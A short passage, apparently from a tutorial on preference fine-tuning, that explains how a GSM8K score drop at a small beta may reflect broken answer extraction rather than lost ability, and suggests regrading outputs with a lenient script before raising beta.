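
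Developers sometimes mistake broken answer extraction for lost ability. In the invented table, the GSM8K loss at a beta of 0.003 amounts to about 70 problems, which one person could read in an afternoon. A quicker check is to regrade the outputs with a lenient script that accepts the correct number anywhere in the last line. If most of the lost problems pass, better formatting in the training pairs might recover them, and raising beta would sacrifice chat quality unnecessarily. Liu and colleagues published only final scores, so broken extraction could account for some of Zephyr's 24-point loss.
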